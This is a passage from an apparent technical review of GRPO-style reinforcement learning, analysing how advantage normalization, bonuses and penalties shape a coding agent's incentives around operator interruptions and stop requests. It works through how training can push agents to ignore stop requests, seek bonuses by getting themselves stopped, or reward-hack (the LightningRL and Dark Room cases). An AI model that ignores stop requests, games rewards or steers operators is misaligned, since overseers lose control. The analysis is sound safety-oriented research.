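A reference of 0.5 increases the noise on choices that don't affect success. With two equally good ways to fix a bug, every attempt gets an advantage of +1 or −1, so the standard deviation is about 0.18 per group whether or not any attempts are interrupted. Under GRPO it was about 0.10 with 5% interruptions, and it would have been zero without them. After 1,000 groups, the typical drift is 5.6 times the learning rate, compared with 3.2 under GRPO with interruptions. That reference suits tasks that the agent solves half the time but is a poor estimate for tasks near 0% or 100%. A baseline that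 follows each task's past success rate would fit better. Nie and colleagues mention one such method, SPO, which replaces the group's mean with a persistent estimate of the value. But SPO would penalize an outage on a mastered task by almost the full reward, as PPO's value model does.

### Adding a virtual success

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, keep the comparison within the group but add one imaginary member that has the highest possible reward. The trainer doesn't generate this extra attempt. It only includes the attempt's reward when computing the mean and the standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group with k successes out of G is therefore normalized as if it had k + 1 successes out of G + 1:

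reward 0: A = −√((k + 1) / (G − k))

reward 1: A = √((G − k) / (k + 1))

In an all-zero group of eight, each attempt gets an advantage of −0.35. With one success, the success gets +1.87 instead of GRPO's +2.65, and each zero gets −0.53 instead of −0.38. With seven successes, the single zero gets −2.83 instead of −2.65. Eight successes still give no signal, because all nine rewards, including the added one, are equal. Nan and colleagues' figures for mixed groups are about 6% smaller because they divide by n − 1 rather than n when computing the standard deviation.

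An outage that stops a whole group therefore gets a penalty about a third as large as with the fixed reference, but all-success groups never get a positive advantage to offset it. Nan and colleagues note that the advantages in a group now always add up to less than zero, which they say encourages exploration but can make training unstable. To compensate, they clip tokens with negative advantages more tightly than those with positive ones.

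They compared NGRPO directly with dynamic sampling by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. On AIME 2025, NGRPO scored 31.3, dynamic sampling 30.3 and GRPO 28.3 on a measure that summarizes accuracy over 1 to 256 attempts per problem. The differences were small for a single attempt, where NGRPO scored 10.9% and the other two scored 10.0%.

The table compares these methods for groups of eight. A task's contribution to the average update is its push multiplied by its share of the training prompts.

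| Method | Advantage of each attempt when all eight score 0 | Push toward ignoring a request that the agent ignores 1% of the time | Push toward success on a task that the agent solves 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.026 | 0.46 |
| Dynamic sampling with new prompts, 61% of groups mixed | group discarded | 0.042 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic sampling with the same prompt redrawn | group discarded | 0.33 | 0.47 |
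| Fixed reference | −1 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| Virtual success | −0.35 | 0.022 | 0.47 |

A trainer can change the learning rate, so the ratio of the last two columns matters more than the absolute values. The push toward ignoring the request is 4% of the push on the ordinary task with the fixed reference, 5% with the virtual success, 6% with GRPO or replacement, and 71% with redrawing. None of these methods makes the push toward ignoring the request negative.

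### Which methods leave the objective alone

These results follow from a general formula. Suppose the attempts are independent and the advantage of each depends only on the rewards in its group. Let a₁ be the average advantage that a success gets across all possible groups, a₀ the average advantage of a zero, and P the recorded success rate on the task. Combining these with the average scores of successes and zeros derived earlier gives

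E[g] = (a₁ − a₀) · ∇P

On a single task, all such methods therefore have the same expected direction, as long as successes get more than zeros on average. The methods differ in how a₁ − a₀ varies between tasks. With the fixed reference, it is 2 for every task, so training raises the plain average of the recorded success rates. With the virtual success, it is 2.2 at a success rate of 1%, 1.9 at 50% and 2.8 at 99%, so this method, like GRPO, gives extra weight to tasks with very low or very high success rates.

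A fixed reference does not change the objective, even when the penalty is much larger than the reward. For example, PSR-NSR, a method that Nan and colleagues tested, assigns +0.1 to each right answer and −1 to each wrong one, so a₁ − a₀ is always 1.1. Even so, one of their training runs collapsed. The number of questions that the model solved on every attempt dropped sharply, while wrong answers surged. They found that training became less stable as the penalty grew relative to the reward. They also cite experiments by others in which keeping all-wrong groups without normalizing the advantages severely degraded performance, while normalizing them or filtering out those groups brought it close to GRPO's.

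Training with Nie and colleagues' fixed reference of +1 and −1 did not collapse in seven runs of 200 steps, so a constant penalty doesn't always cause collapse. But the formula describes only the average of the first update on a batch, and large negative updates can damage the model even when the average direction is correct. An outage is particularly bad because it can fill a large part of a batch with attempts that all get −1, and their scores cancel only on average, not within a single batch.

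### Confidence and entropy as signals

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, change the objective itself. Their method, LENS, penalizes wrong answers more when the model was more confident in them. It measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens, c. In an all-wrong group, the adjusted reward of an answer is

r = −(1/G) · c / (D − c)

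where D is twice the highest confidence in the group. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplies the result by 0.25 to limit the influence of these groups.

Because the advantages sum to zero, the trainer makes the most confident answers less likely and the least confident ones more likely, instead of pushing the whole group down. Suppose all eight agents obey a stop request, seven with a confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.80. The seven each get an advantage of −0.001, and the other gets +0.007. If the loss pools tokens, the updates cancel out for any tokens that all eight share, such as the words of a standard acknowledgment. In these groups, the method therefore favors less common ways of obeying but doesn't penalize obedience itself.

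Hidden interruptions no longer average out completely under LENS. Feng and colleagues show that the theoretical version of their update maximizes the success rate minus a confidence-weighted penalty on wrong answers. An interrupted attempt counts as a wrong answer, so its penalty depends on how confident the agent was when the operator stopped it. Over many interruptions, this should make the agent less confident, even if its confidence had nothing to do with the shutdowns. The small multiplier limits the effect in all-zero groups.

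On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, LENS raised the accuracy of single answers from 54.1% to 56.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one, averaged over two runs each. In one GRPO run with groups of 16, every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of the groups early in training and in about 35% at the end, so LENS had many groups to work with.

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-ZVP, which applies ordinary GRPO to mixed groups. In uniform groups, it rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones directly, and adjusts the size of the signal for each token using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it chose that token. Le and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 8.61 points over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. RL-ZVP, too, treats an all-zero group caused by an outage or by obedience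 as eight wrong answers. The formula for a₁ − a₀ doesn't cover RL-ZVP, because the method's advantages depend on the tokens as well as the rewards.

Later comparisons are less favorable. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP and LENS to the same GRPO system for two small models (0.8 and 2 billion parameters), and both scored close to the GRPO baseline. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy shows where the model was uncertain but not whether the token was right, so the signal may reinforce confused choices. Its own method estimates whether each token is likely to be correct, and it outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average when training used only uniform groups.

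A second reward can also separate attempts that all failed or all succeeded. *Prism-GRPO* adds a continuous quality score to the binary reward, so exact ties almost never occur and every group gives a gradient. The agent's learning from an all-zero group then depends on that score. *LightningRL* trains a model to produce text quickly as well as correctly, and reports that when every answer in a group was wrong, the speed reward dominated and often led to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better. It therefore keeps a group only if at least one answer is right. For a coding agent, a score for partial progress would rank eight obedient attempts by how much they did before stopping, so the attempt that stopped most promptly could get the lowest advantage.

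Some methods bring in a stronger model as a teacher when the whole group fails. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* describes two of them. ReLIFT trains the model on the teacher's solutions to the hardest questions, and RSTG trains it to imitate the teacher on all-wrong groups. In the paper's tests, both beat the GRPO baseline on tasks with images but did worse on text and video. If the group failed because every agent obeyed a request to stop, the teacher's solution would be a finished repair. Training on it would show the agent how to carry on after such a request, even if the agent had never ignored one itself.

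## Removing the division by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty on an interrupted episode two to three times larger in groups of eight, and a trainer can leave the division out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of a method they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Dr. GRPO uses the mean-centered advantage. It also divides each response's loss by a constant instead of by the response's length.

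The constant divisor removes the extra penalty per token that the original averaging puts on short failures, such as interrupted episodes. Liu and colleagues were concerned with long wrong answers, which got a smaller penalty per token than short ones, so models learned to write longer wrong answers. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, Dr. GRPO led to much shorter wrong answers than GRPO at similar accuracy. Since they removed both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the division by the standard deviation.

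### The leave-one-out baseline

An older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), never had the division. It compares each episode with the mean of its siblings and leaves the episode's own reward out of the baseline. Let bᵢ be the mean reward of the other G − 1 episodes. The group's total reward is then rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so

mean(r) = (rᵢ + (G − 1) · bᵢ) / G

Subtracting this from rᵢ gives

rᵢ − mean(r) = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

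Multiplying the mean-centered advantage by G/(G − 1) gives exactly the RLOO advantage for any rewards. With groups of eight, the factor is 8/7. An interrupted episode with seven successful siblings gets an advantage of −0.875 from mean-centering and −1 from RLOO. Using a slightly higher learning rate with mean-centering makes the two methods identical.

RLOO is unbiased, meaning that its update, averaged over all the groups the policy could produce, equals the gradient of the average reward. The mean-centered update is, on average, proportional to that gradient. These results hold for the first update on a batch, when token scores are summed rather than averaged over each response. The gradient is that of the reward the trainer records, so an unbiased method still trains the agent to avoid any shutdowns that its choices can affect.

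The guarantee also requires that an episode's actions not affect its siblings' rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) studies rewards that break this condition, such as bonuses for answers that differ from the rest of the group. It proves that the expected mean-centered update credits each episode with its own reward plus α times its effect on the siblings' total reward, where α = −1/(G − 1). The gradient of the group's average reward would instead have α = +1.

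Crashes can create the same dependence. Suppose eight siblings share a machine, and the first agent runs a command that uses so much memory that a sibling crashes. If that sibling would otherwise have passed, its reward falls by 1, and the mean reward of the first agent's siblings falls by 1/7. The first agent's RLOO advantage rises by 1/7, so the update makes the command slightly more likely even though it made a sibling fail. If the siblings run on separate machines, the crash affects another task's group and doesn't change the first agent's advantage.

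### The arcsine objective

With the division, GRPO maximizes something other than the average success rate. For a task with recorded success rate P, the expected GRPO update is E[σ] · ∇P / (P(1 − P)). As the group grows, the standard deviation σ of its rewards approaches √(P(1 − P)), and the update approaches

∇P / √(P(1 − P)) = ∇ (2 arcsin √P)

The equality holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin √P with respect to P is 1/√(P(1 − P)). In large groups, GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin √P over the tasks, while the mean-centered version raises the average of P. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), who showed that, apart from clipping, GRPO amounts to RLOO with 2 arcsin √P as its reward. Statisticians have long used the same function for proportions because it makes the sampling error about the same size whatever the true proportion.

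Since 2 arcsin √P always rises with P, both objectives rank strategies the same way on a single task with rewards of 0 and 1. The rankings can differ when a change in the policy helps one task and hurts another. The table gives the value of one extra percentage point of success, relative to a point on a task that the agent solves half the time.

| Recorded success rate | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight | Without the division |
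|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 5% or 95% | 2.3 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1% or 99% | 5.0 | 1.41 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. With groups of eight, the bias is mild, never exceeding a factor of 1.43, because most groups from these questions are uniform and contribute nothing. Bay and Yearick also found a smaller bias at practical group sizes, using the Big-Math solve rates. In the large-group limit, problems the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

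Hidden interruptions at rate q lower the recorded success rate from p, the rate without interruptions, to p(1 − q), so GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √(p(1 − q)). This reduces the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to easy tasks. If operators stop 5% of episodes, the recorded rate can't exceed 95%. On a task that the agent solves 99% of the time, the update then falls to 40% of its size without interruptions in very large groups, and to 89% in groups of eight. Without the division, the update falls to 95% of its size on every task, so the interruptions don't change the relative weight of tasks.

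### What changes for interrupted episodes and stop requests

Removing the division reduces the penalty on a stopped attempt with seven successful siblings from −2.65 to −0.875, but part of this reduction occurs because all updates become smaller. The table therefore also shows each method's penalty relative to its own update on a task that the agent solves half the time.

| Groups of eight | With the division | Without the division |
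|---|---|---|
| Expected push toward success on a task the agent solves 50% of the time | 0.464 | 0.219 |
| Expected push toward ignoring a stop request that the agent ignores 1% of the time | 0.0258 | 0.0087 |
| The same, relative to the first row | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Typical random push per group when 5% of attempts at a mastered task are stopped | 0.103 | 0.036 |
| The same, relative to the first row | 22% | 16% |

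The random push in the table is the standard deviation of the update to a choice between two equally good ways to fix a bug. Removing the division cuts this push by about a quarter relative to useful learning. It also narrows the gap in penalties between tasks. With the division, a lone zero among seven successes is penalized 2.65 times as much as a zero in an evenly split group, and without it the ratio is 1.75.

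Without the division, the push toward ignoring the stop request is 0.875 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0087, which is a third of GRPO's push but has the same sign in every batch. With a learning rate of 1 on this one logit, the frequency of ignoring the request doubles from 1% to 2% in about 20 groups under GRPO and about 59 groups without the division. If the trainer raises the learning rate so that the unnormalized method learns the 50% task as quickly as GRPO does, the doubling takes about 28 groups, so the division speeds it up by a factor of about 1.4.

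A factor of 1.4 can occasionally change what the agent learns. Suppose a habit, such as skimming past messages from the operator, raises the rate at which the agent ignores stop requests from 1% to 3%, but lowers its success on another, equally common kind of task from 50% to 47.5%. Without the division, the loss of 2.5 points outweighs the gain of 2 points, so training weakens the habit. With the division, each point gained on the stop-request tasks counts about 1.4 times as much, so the gain is worth 2.8 points and training strengthens the habit.

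### Graded rewards and the wrong strategy

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the division can do limited damage because it never changes which strategy looks better on a single task, but with graded rewards it can. For example, an agent might choose between a safe route that always earns 0.5 and a risky one that earns 0.6 when the agent finishes. If interruptions stop 30% of the attempts on the risky route and those earn 0, the risky route earns 0.42 on average, less than the safe one.

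With groups of two, only pairs whose attempts take different routes affect the choice of route. When both attempts take the same route, their advantages are equal and opposite, so their effects on that choice cancel.

| Result of the risky attempt | Probability | Reward, risky and safe | Mean-centered advantage of the risky attempt | Normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes | 70% | 0.6 and 0.5 | +0.05 | +1 |
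| An interruption stops it | 30% | 0 and 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.42 and 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.40 |

Gao and colleagues point out that normalizing a pair of rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. Winning by 0.1 then counts as much as losing by 0.5. The risky route wins 70% of the pairs, so GRPO moves the policy toward it until the agent always takes it, and the average reward falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Without the division, training moves the policy toward the safe route. Any small bonus or penalty that a trainer adds to the reward can lose its scale in the same way.

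Larger groups reduce the error if interruptions affect attempts independently, because the standard deviation then varies less from group to group. With groups of eight, the normalized update favors the risky route until the agent takes it about 64% of the time, after which it favors the other route. At 64%, the average reward is about 0.45. If instead all the risky attempts run on one server and an interruption stops them all together, each group contains only two different rewards. The update is then the same size whichever route earns more, and the risky route earns more in 70% of the groups, so GRPO favors it at every group size.

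However, if the operators stop attempts only during training, the risky route will earn more after deployment, and here the division happens to push the agent toward it.

### Calibration

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found the same failure in experiments where models predicted the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each question, the trainer sampled several predictions and rewarded each with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcome. With this reward, a model earns the most on average by stating the true probability.

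The first experiment had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. The model was a table that chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. After training with GRPO, it predicted 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below. In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a measured trait of a cell, using results from laboratory experiments.

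Calibration error is the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, averaged over ten bins of predictions. GRPO's error was 0.24 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second. GRPO without the division, RLOO and PPO all had errors of at most 0.005 in the first and 0.04 in the second. Because the two versions of GRPO differed only in the division, this is much cleaner evidence about its effect than the Dr. GRPO experiment. Accuracy was 75% for every method in the first experiment and 67% or 68% in the second, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

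Their explanation matches the example of the two routes. Suppose the true probability of yes is 70% and the model compares a prediction of 70% with one of 90%. When the outcome is yes, the 90% prediction earns slightly more reward (−0.11 against −0.36). When it is no, the 90% prediction earns much less (−2.30 against −1.20). The 70% prediction is better on average, at −0.61 against −0.76, but the 90% prediction earns more 70% of the time. Once the policy has concentrated on high probabilities, groups where the outcome is no have a larger standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec show that this bias grows as the policy becomes more overconfident, so the effect reinforces itself.

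Interruptions resemble these outcomes because chance partly determines the reward, and an option that usually does slightly better sometimes does much worse. But in the calibration experiments, every prediction in a group faced the same outcome, as when an outage hits all the risky attempts together, whereas many interruptions stop a single episode. The experiments also used graded rewards. If a coding agent earns 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, this failure can't occur within a single task, but it can if the trainer gives partial credit.

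### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing the size of each step. Optimizers usually take smaller steps where the objective curves sharply. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a question's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. This variance is small when the model almost always or almost never solves the question, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the step larger. Their convergence proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and questions whose gradients don't interfere. Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better guarantee than the unnormalized method if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4.

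In mathematics tests with groups of eight, dividing by each group's standard deviation raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, from 95.1% to 97.2% on easier GSM8K problems, from 84.2% to 87.1% on harder ones, and from 54.1% to 58.3% on MATH problems of the second difficulty level. The learning rate was the one that worked best for the unnormalized method, which if anything favors that method. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch gave results in between.

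The advantage disappeared for a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 68% of its training problems. It reached 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Ge and colleagues explain that with groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.5, and that the remaining unsolved problems were of similar difficulty. When they trained the same model on harder problems, it scored about 6 points higher with the division on a set of competition questions, but that was a single run with a small test.

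This defense requires the reward to depend only on the answer, which is not the case when operators interrupt attempts. If the agent solves a task 99% of the time and operators stop 5% of its attempts, the standard deviation of the recorded rewards is 0.24, compared with 0.10 without interruptions. The increase comes from the shutdowns and is unrelated to curvature, so in large groups dividing by the standard deviation makes the step less than half its theoretical length. This only slows training, and the effect is small in groups of eight.

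Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the division but draws each question with a probability proportional to its recent standard deviation. In theory the two factors cancel, and the expected update points in the same direction as the plain gradient. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% in the 7-billion-parameter experiment, a point above the unnormalized method. But a shutdown would cause extra training on a task that the agent has already mastered. Such a task would otherwise almost never be drawn. One stopped attempt among eight raises its running standard deviation by 0.03, which makes it about 7% as likely to be drawn as a task the agent solves half the time.

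For stop requests, the choice between the two objectives mostly affects how fast the agent learns to ignore them. Both objectives reach their maximum when the agent succeeds at every task, including those where it can succeed only by ignoring a request to stop. Bay and Yearick show that the division can make little difference by the end of training. They simulated 6,000 tasks, each with a single logit, for 150 steps in groups of eight. On the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. If those had been tasks where only ignoring a stop request earned the reward, the policy trained without the division would have ended up ignoring 88% of the requests.

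## Explicit penalties and bonuses after normalization

So far, every interrupted episode has received a 0. A trainer could instead subtract a small penalty from the score of an interrupted episode, or add a small bonus when an agent stops as asked. Designers usually keep these adjustments small relative to the reward of 1 for passing the tests, so that they only break ties. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so even a small adjustment has a large effect when the other attempts all score the same.

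### A penalty of 0.01 and a penalty of 1

Suppose a bug is too hard for the agent. Seven attempts fail and get a reward of 0. An operator interrupts the eighth, and the trainer gives it −0.01. The group's mean is −0.00125 and its standard deviation is 0.0033. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the interrupted attempt an advantage of −2.65 and each ordinary failure +0.38. A penalty of −1 would produce the same advantages, because the distances from the mean and the standard deviation would both be 100 times larger. Without a penalty, every advantage would be 0 and the group would have no effect on the policy.

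A bonus works the same way with the signs reversed, as the table shows.

| Group of eight | Reward of the eighth attempt | Its normalized advantage | Advantage of an ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven failures, one interrupted attempt | −0.01 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Seven failures, one interrupted attempt | −1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Seven failures, one attempt that obeyed a stop request | +0.01 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
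| Four successes, three failures, one attempt that obeyed | +0.01 | −0.985 | −1.005 |

In the last row the bonus has almost no effect. Two attempts in the same group differ in advantage by the difference in their rewards divided by the group's standard deviation. A difference of 0.01 becomes 3.02 when the standard deviation is 0.0033, and 0.02 when four successes raise it to 0.5. The effect of a bonus therefore depends on the group's standard deviation as well as on the coefficient the designer sets. The same 0.01 has about 150 times as much influence on a bug that no attempt solved as on one that half the attempts solved, and groups with no successes are common in agent training.

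If the interruptions are hidden, the penalty still averages out but adds noise where there was none. On a task the agent never solves, with 5% of attempts interrupted, the random push on a choice between two equivalent approaches rises from zero to about 0.10 per group, the same as on a mastered task.

If the agent's behavior affects the risk of interruption, the penalty also adds a bias. In the earlier crash example, 27% of careful repairs and 9% of quick patches were interrupted. On a bug that neither approach ever fixes, a reward of 0 for crashes favors neither. Any negative reward, however small, pushes an agent that uses both equally often toward the quick patch. This push is about a fifth as strong as GRPO's push toward success on a task the agent solves half the time.

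### The Dark Room experiments

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested what a small extra reward does to agents under GRPO. Wang registered predictions about the study's 74 training runs before they finished. Most runs used a 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, with groups of four. At every step the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a fixed rule scored the prediction. The trainer then added 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step to the reward. Over an episode, these additions total at most 0.1, which is 1% of the reward of 10 for completing the household task.

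All eleven runs that combined this reward with the ordinary division by the standard deviation collapsed. They covered three model sizes, several group sizes and two of the environments. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Wang replayed one collapsed agent and found that it visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. An agent that stays put can easily predict what it will see next.

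The algebra is the same as for the penalty of 0.01. In a group where every attempt fails, let sᵢ be attempt i's total change in prediction score and λ the coefficient. If nothing else differs between the attempts, the advantage is

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − mean(s)) / (λ · std(s) + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

The coefficient λ cancels as long as λ · std(s) is much larger than ε, which was one millionth in these runs. Wang trained with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages in all-zero groups were about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. These advantages exceed the limit of 2.65 because the trainer computed the standard deviation over every step of every attempt in the group. With up to 200 values, the limit rises to about 14.

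The collapse reinforces itself because more groups score all zeros on the task as the agent succeeds less often, and in those groups the prediction reward determines the update.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. Success was then 51.6% with the prediction reward. Without that reward, it was 52.6% for the mean-centered version and 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, so the reward brought no benefit even when it caused no collapse. Making the same change after a collapse didn't help, and success stayed at 0% for another 50 steps. Discarding all-zero groups while keeping the division also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%.

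Wang also tried the prediction reward with other methods. RLOO, PPO and a method that divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch all avoided the collapse, while GiGPO, which still divides within groups, collapsed. This is strong evidence that dividing within groups caused the collapse. Most of these runs used a single random seed, and all the main comparisons used one family of models, so the exact success rates are less certain than the difference between collapse and normal training.

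Applying the result to interruptions is an inference, because the signal rewarded predictions and arrived at every step, whereas most episodes are never interrupted. In one control, Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of similar variance, which the agent couldn't influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never got stuck at zero. This control is the closest match to a small penalty for hidden interruptions, although the noise was far more frequent. The other relevant control, the baseline, included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. GRPO amplified this penalty in all-zero groups too, but the baseline runs stayed healthy. An agent can avoid invalid actions while still doing the task, but it can earn perfect prediction scores by doing nothing. An interruption penalty could resemble either signal, depending on whether the easiest way to avoid interruptions is to work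 more carefully or to give up early.

### A penalty of −1 among successes

Once a group contains successes, the size of a penalty matters again, but the penalty also changes the advantages of the other attempts. In a group with four successes, two ordinary failures and two interrupted attempts, scoring the interrupted attempts at −1 instead of 0 lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.83.

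| Attempt | Advantage with interruptions at 0 | Advantage with interruptions at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Ordinary failure | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| Interrupted | −1.00 | −1.51 |

The penalty on interrupted attempts grows by only half, while the penalty on a broken patch falls by 70%. The gap between a working fix and a broken one shrinks from 2.00 to 1.21, so the agent learns less from the group about fixing the bug. In a group with one success, three failures and four interrupted attempts, each broken patch even gets a positive advantage, +0.54, because it scored above the group's mean. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the gap between success and failure would stay at 1, but ordinary failures would still get a higher advantage than before, because the mean would fall just as much.

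Some trainers deliberately use a penalty of −1. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for software-repair agents that gives 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, but replaces that score with −1 if the attempt ends with a malformed tool call, a submission without the exact required command, or a single response that hits its length limit. An attempt that runs out of turns, total tokens or time keeps its test score, which is normally 0 for unfinished work. Liu, Wang and colleagues reason that such an attempt was a real effort and that penalizing it further would discourage exploration.

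The −1 override is mainly meant to keep agents from gaining by stopping early. Some training set-ups subtract a length penalty that grows with the share of the budget an attempt uses. An agent that breaks off after two turns then loses almost nothing and can score higher than one that makes an honest attempt and fails after a hundred. With the −1, breaking off scores worse than the honest failure. The main Arctic-SWE run had no length penalty, and the paper calls the override nearly inert there. The team kept it partly so that runs with and without a length penalty would differ in only one setting. The system doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the −1 keeps its size relative to the other rewards.

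These rules target faults in the model's own output, and episodes interrupted from outside keep their test score. But if an agent obeys a stop request with a plain message instead of the required submission command, the trainer may treat the ending as invalid and score the episode −1, below an agent that ignored the request and failed.

### What bonus makes obedience neutral

A bonus for obeying a stop request has to offset the reward the agent gives up by stopping. In the earlier example, each of eight sibling attempts ignores the request 1% of the time, so nearly every mixed group contains one attempt that carried on and seven that obeyed. Now suppose carrying on fixes the bug only 75% of the time. Obedient attempts get a bonus b instead of 0, and attempts that carry on get only their test result.

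Under GRPO, for any bonus b strictly between 0 and 1, the attempt that carried on has an advantage of +2.65 if it passed, since its reward of 1 is above b, and −2.65 if it failed, since its reward of 0 is below b. The average advantage is half of 2.65 in favor of carrying on. Without a bonus, a failed attempt would get the same reward as the obedient ones and produce no update, so the average would be three quarters of 2.65. A bonus of 0.01 therefore reduces the push toward ignoring the request by about a third, and a bonus of 0.99 reduces it hardly any further. If carrying on worked only 40% of the time, a bonus of 0.01 would be enough to teach obedience. At b = 1, a successful disobedient attempt gets the same reward as the obedient ones, and the average push switches abruptly to favor obedience.

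Subtracting the mean without dividing, as Dr. GRPO does, makes the bonus behave as a designer would expect. The push is proportional to 0.75 − b, so it shrinks to zero at b = 0.75, the agent's success rate when it carries on. But large rewards can swamp small ones. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. After ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of its outputs had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, although tool-calling accuracy was similar (29.3% against 30.2%). They attribute the formatting failure to instability. The difference in scale between the two rewards may also have contributed, and a small bonus for obedience could be swamped in the same way.

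A larger constant ε in the denominator is a compromise between the two methods. With ε = 0.1, an interrupted attempt among seven zeros gets an advantage of −0.08 if its reward is −0.01 and −2.03 if its reward is −1, so the size of the penalty matters again. In the stop-request example, obedience becomes neutral at a bonus of about 0.90. Raising ε to 1 lowers this to 0.78, close to the value for mean-centering.

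GDPO instead normalizes each reward component within the group, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds them. A final normalization over the whole batch keeps the scale stable. In an example with two attempts and two binary rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better attempt earned one reward or both, while GDPO's advantages are twice as large if it earned both. For the stop request, only the weight on the bonus matters, because normalization removes the bonus's raw size. An attempt that carries on always gets −2.65 in the obedience component, and in the test component it gets +2.65 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The two components balance when the weight on obedience is about 0.75 of the weight on the tests.

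| Advantage, groups of eight | Neutral bonus if carrying on always works | Neutral bonus if it works 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ε close to zero | 1 | none in practice, since the push switches direction at 1 |
| GRPO, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Mean-centered | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each component normalized separately | any size, with equal weights | any size, with a weight of about 0.75 |

*MO-GRPO* (2025) sets reward weights automatically by scaling each reward function according to the variance of its values, so that all contribute evenly. If a trainer applied this within each group, any positive bonus for obeying an interruption would make obeying neutral when carrying on always works, and would favor obeying when carrying on sometimes fails.

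The neutral value differs between tasks, since an agent might fix one bug 95% of the time and another only 20%. With mean-centered advantages, a bonus of 1 would be enough to avoid penalizing interruption on any task, but on the harder bug, being asked to stop would earn 0.8 more on average than carrying on. If the agent can influence whether it is asked to stop, for example by asking the operator whether it should continue, training would teach it to seek such requests. Under GRPO, even a tiny bonus can teach this. If no attempt solves a task and one attempt gets itself stopped and collects 0.01, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65.

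The designer's weights may not control the outcome closely either. In mathematics training with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit, Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Results were more predictable when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. That fix can't work for obedience, because an agent that stops halfway through a repair will normally fail the tests.

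Evidence on separate normalization is mixed. GDPO raised the tool-calling model's share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7% and its accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. But when Wang normalized the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution to a tenth, the agents did not collapse but still did worse than matching runs without that reward. Two runs with it won scores of 27.9% and 32.1% on 140 test games, against 42.9% and 40.7% for the runs without it. Separate normalization still stretches tiny differences within a component to a fixed size, so a coefficient applied within the component still cancels out.

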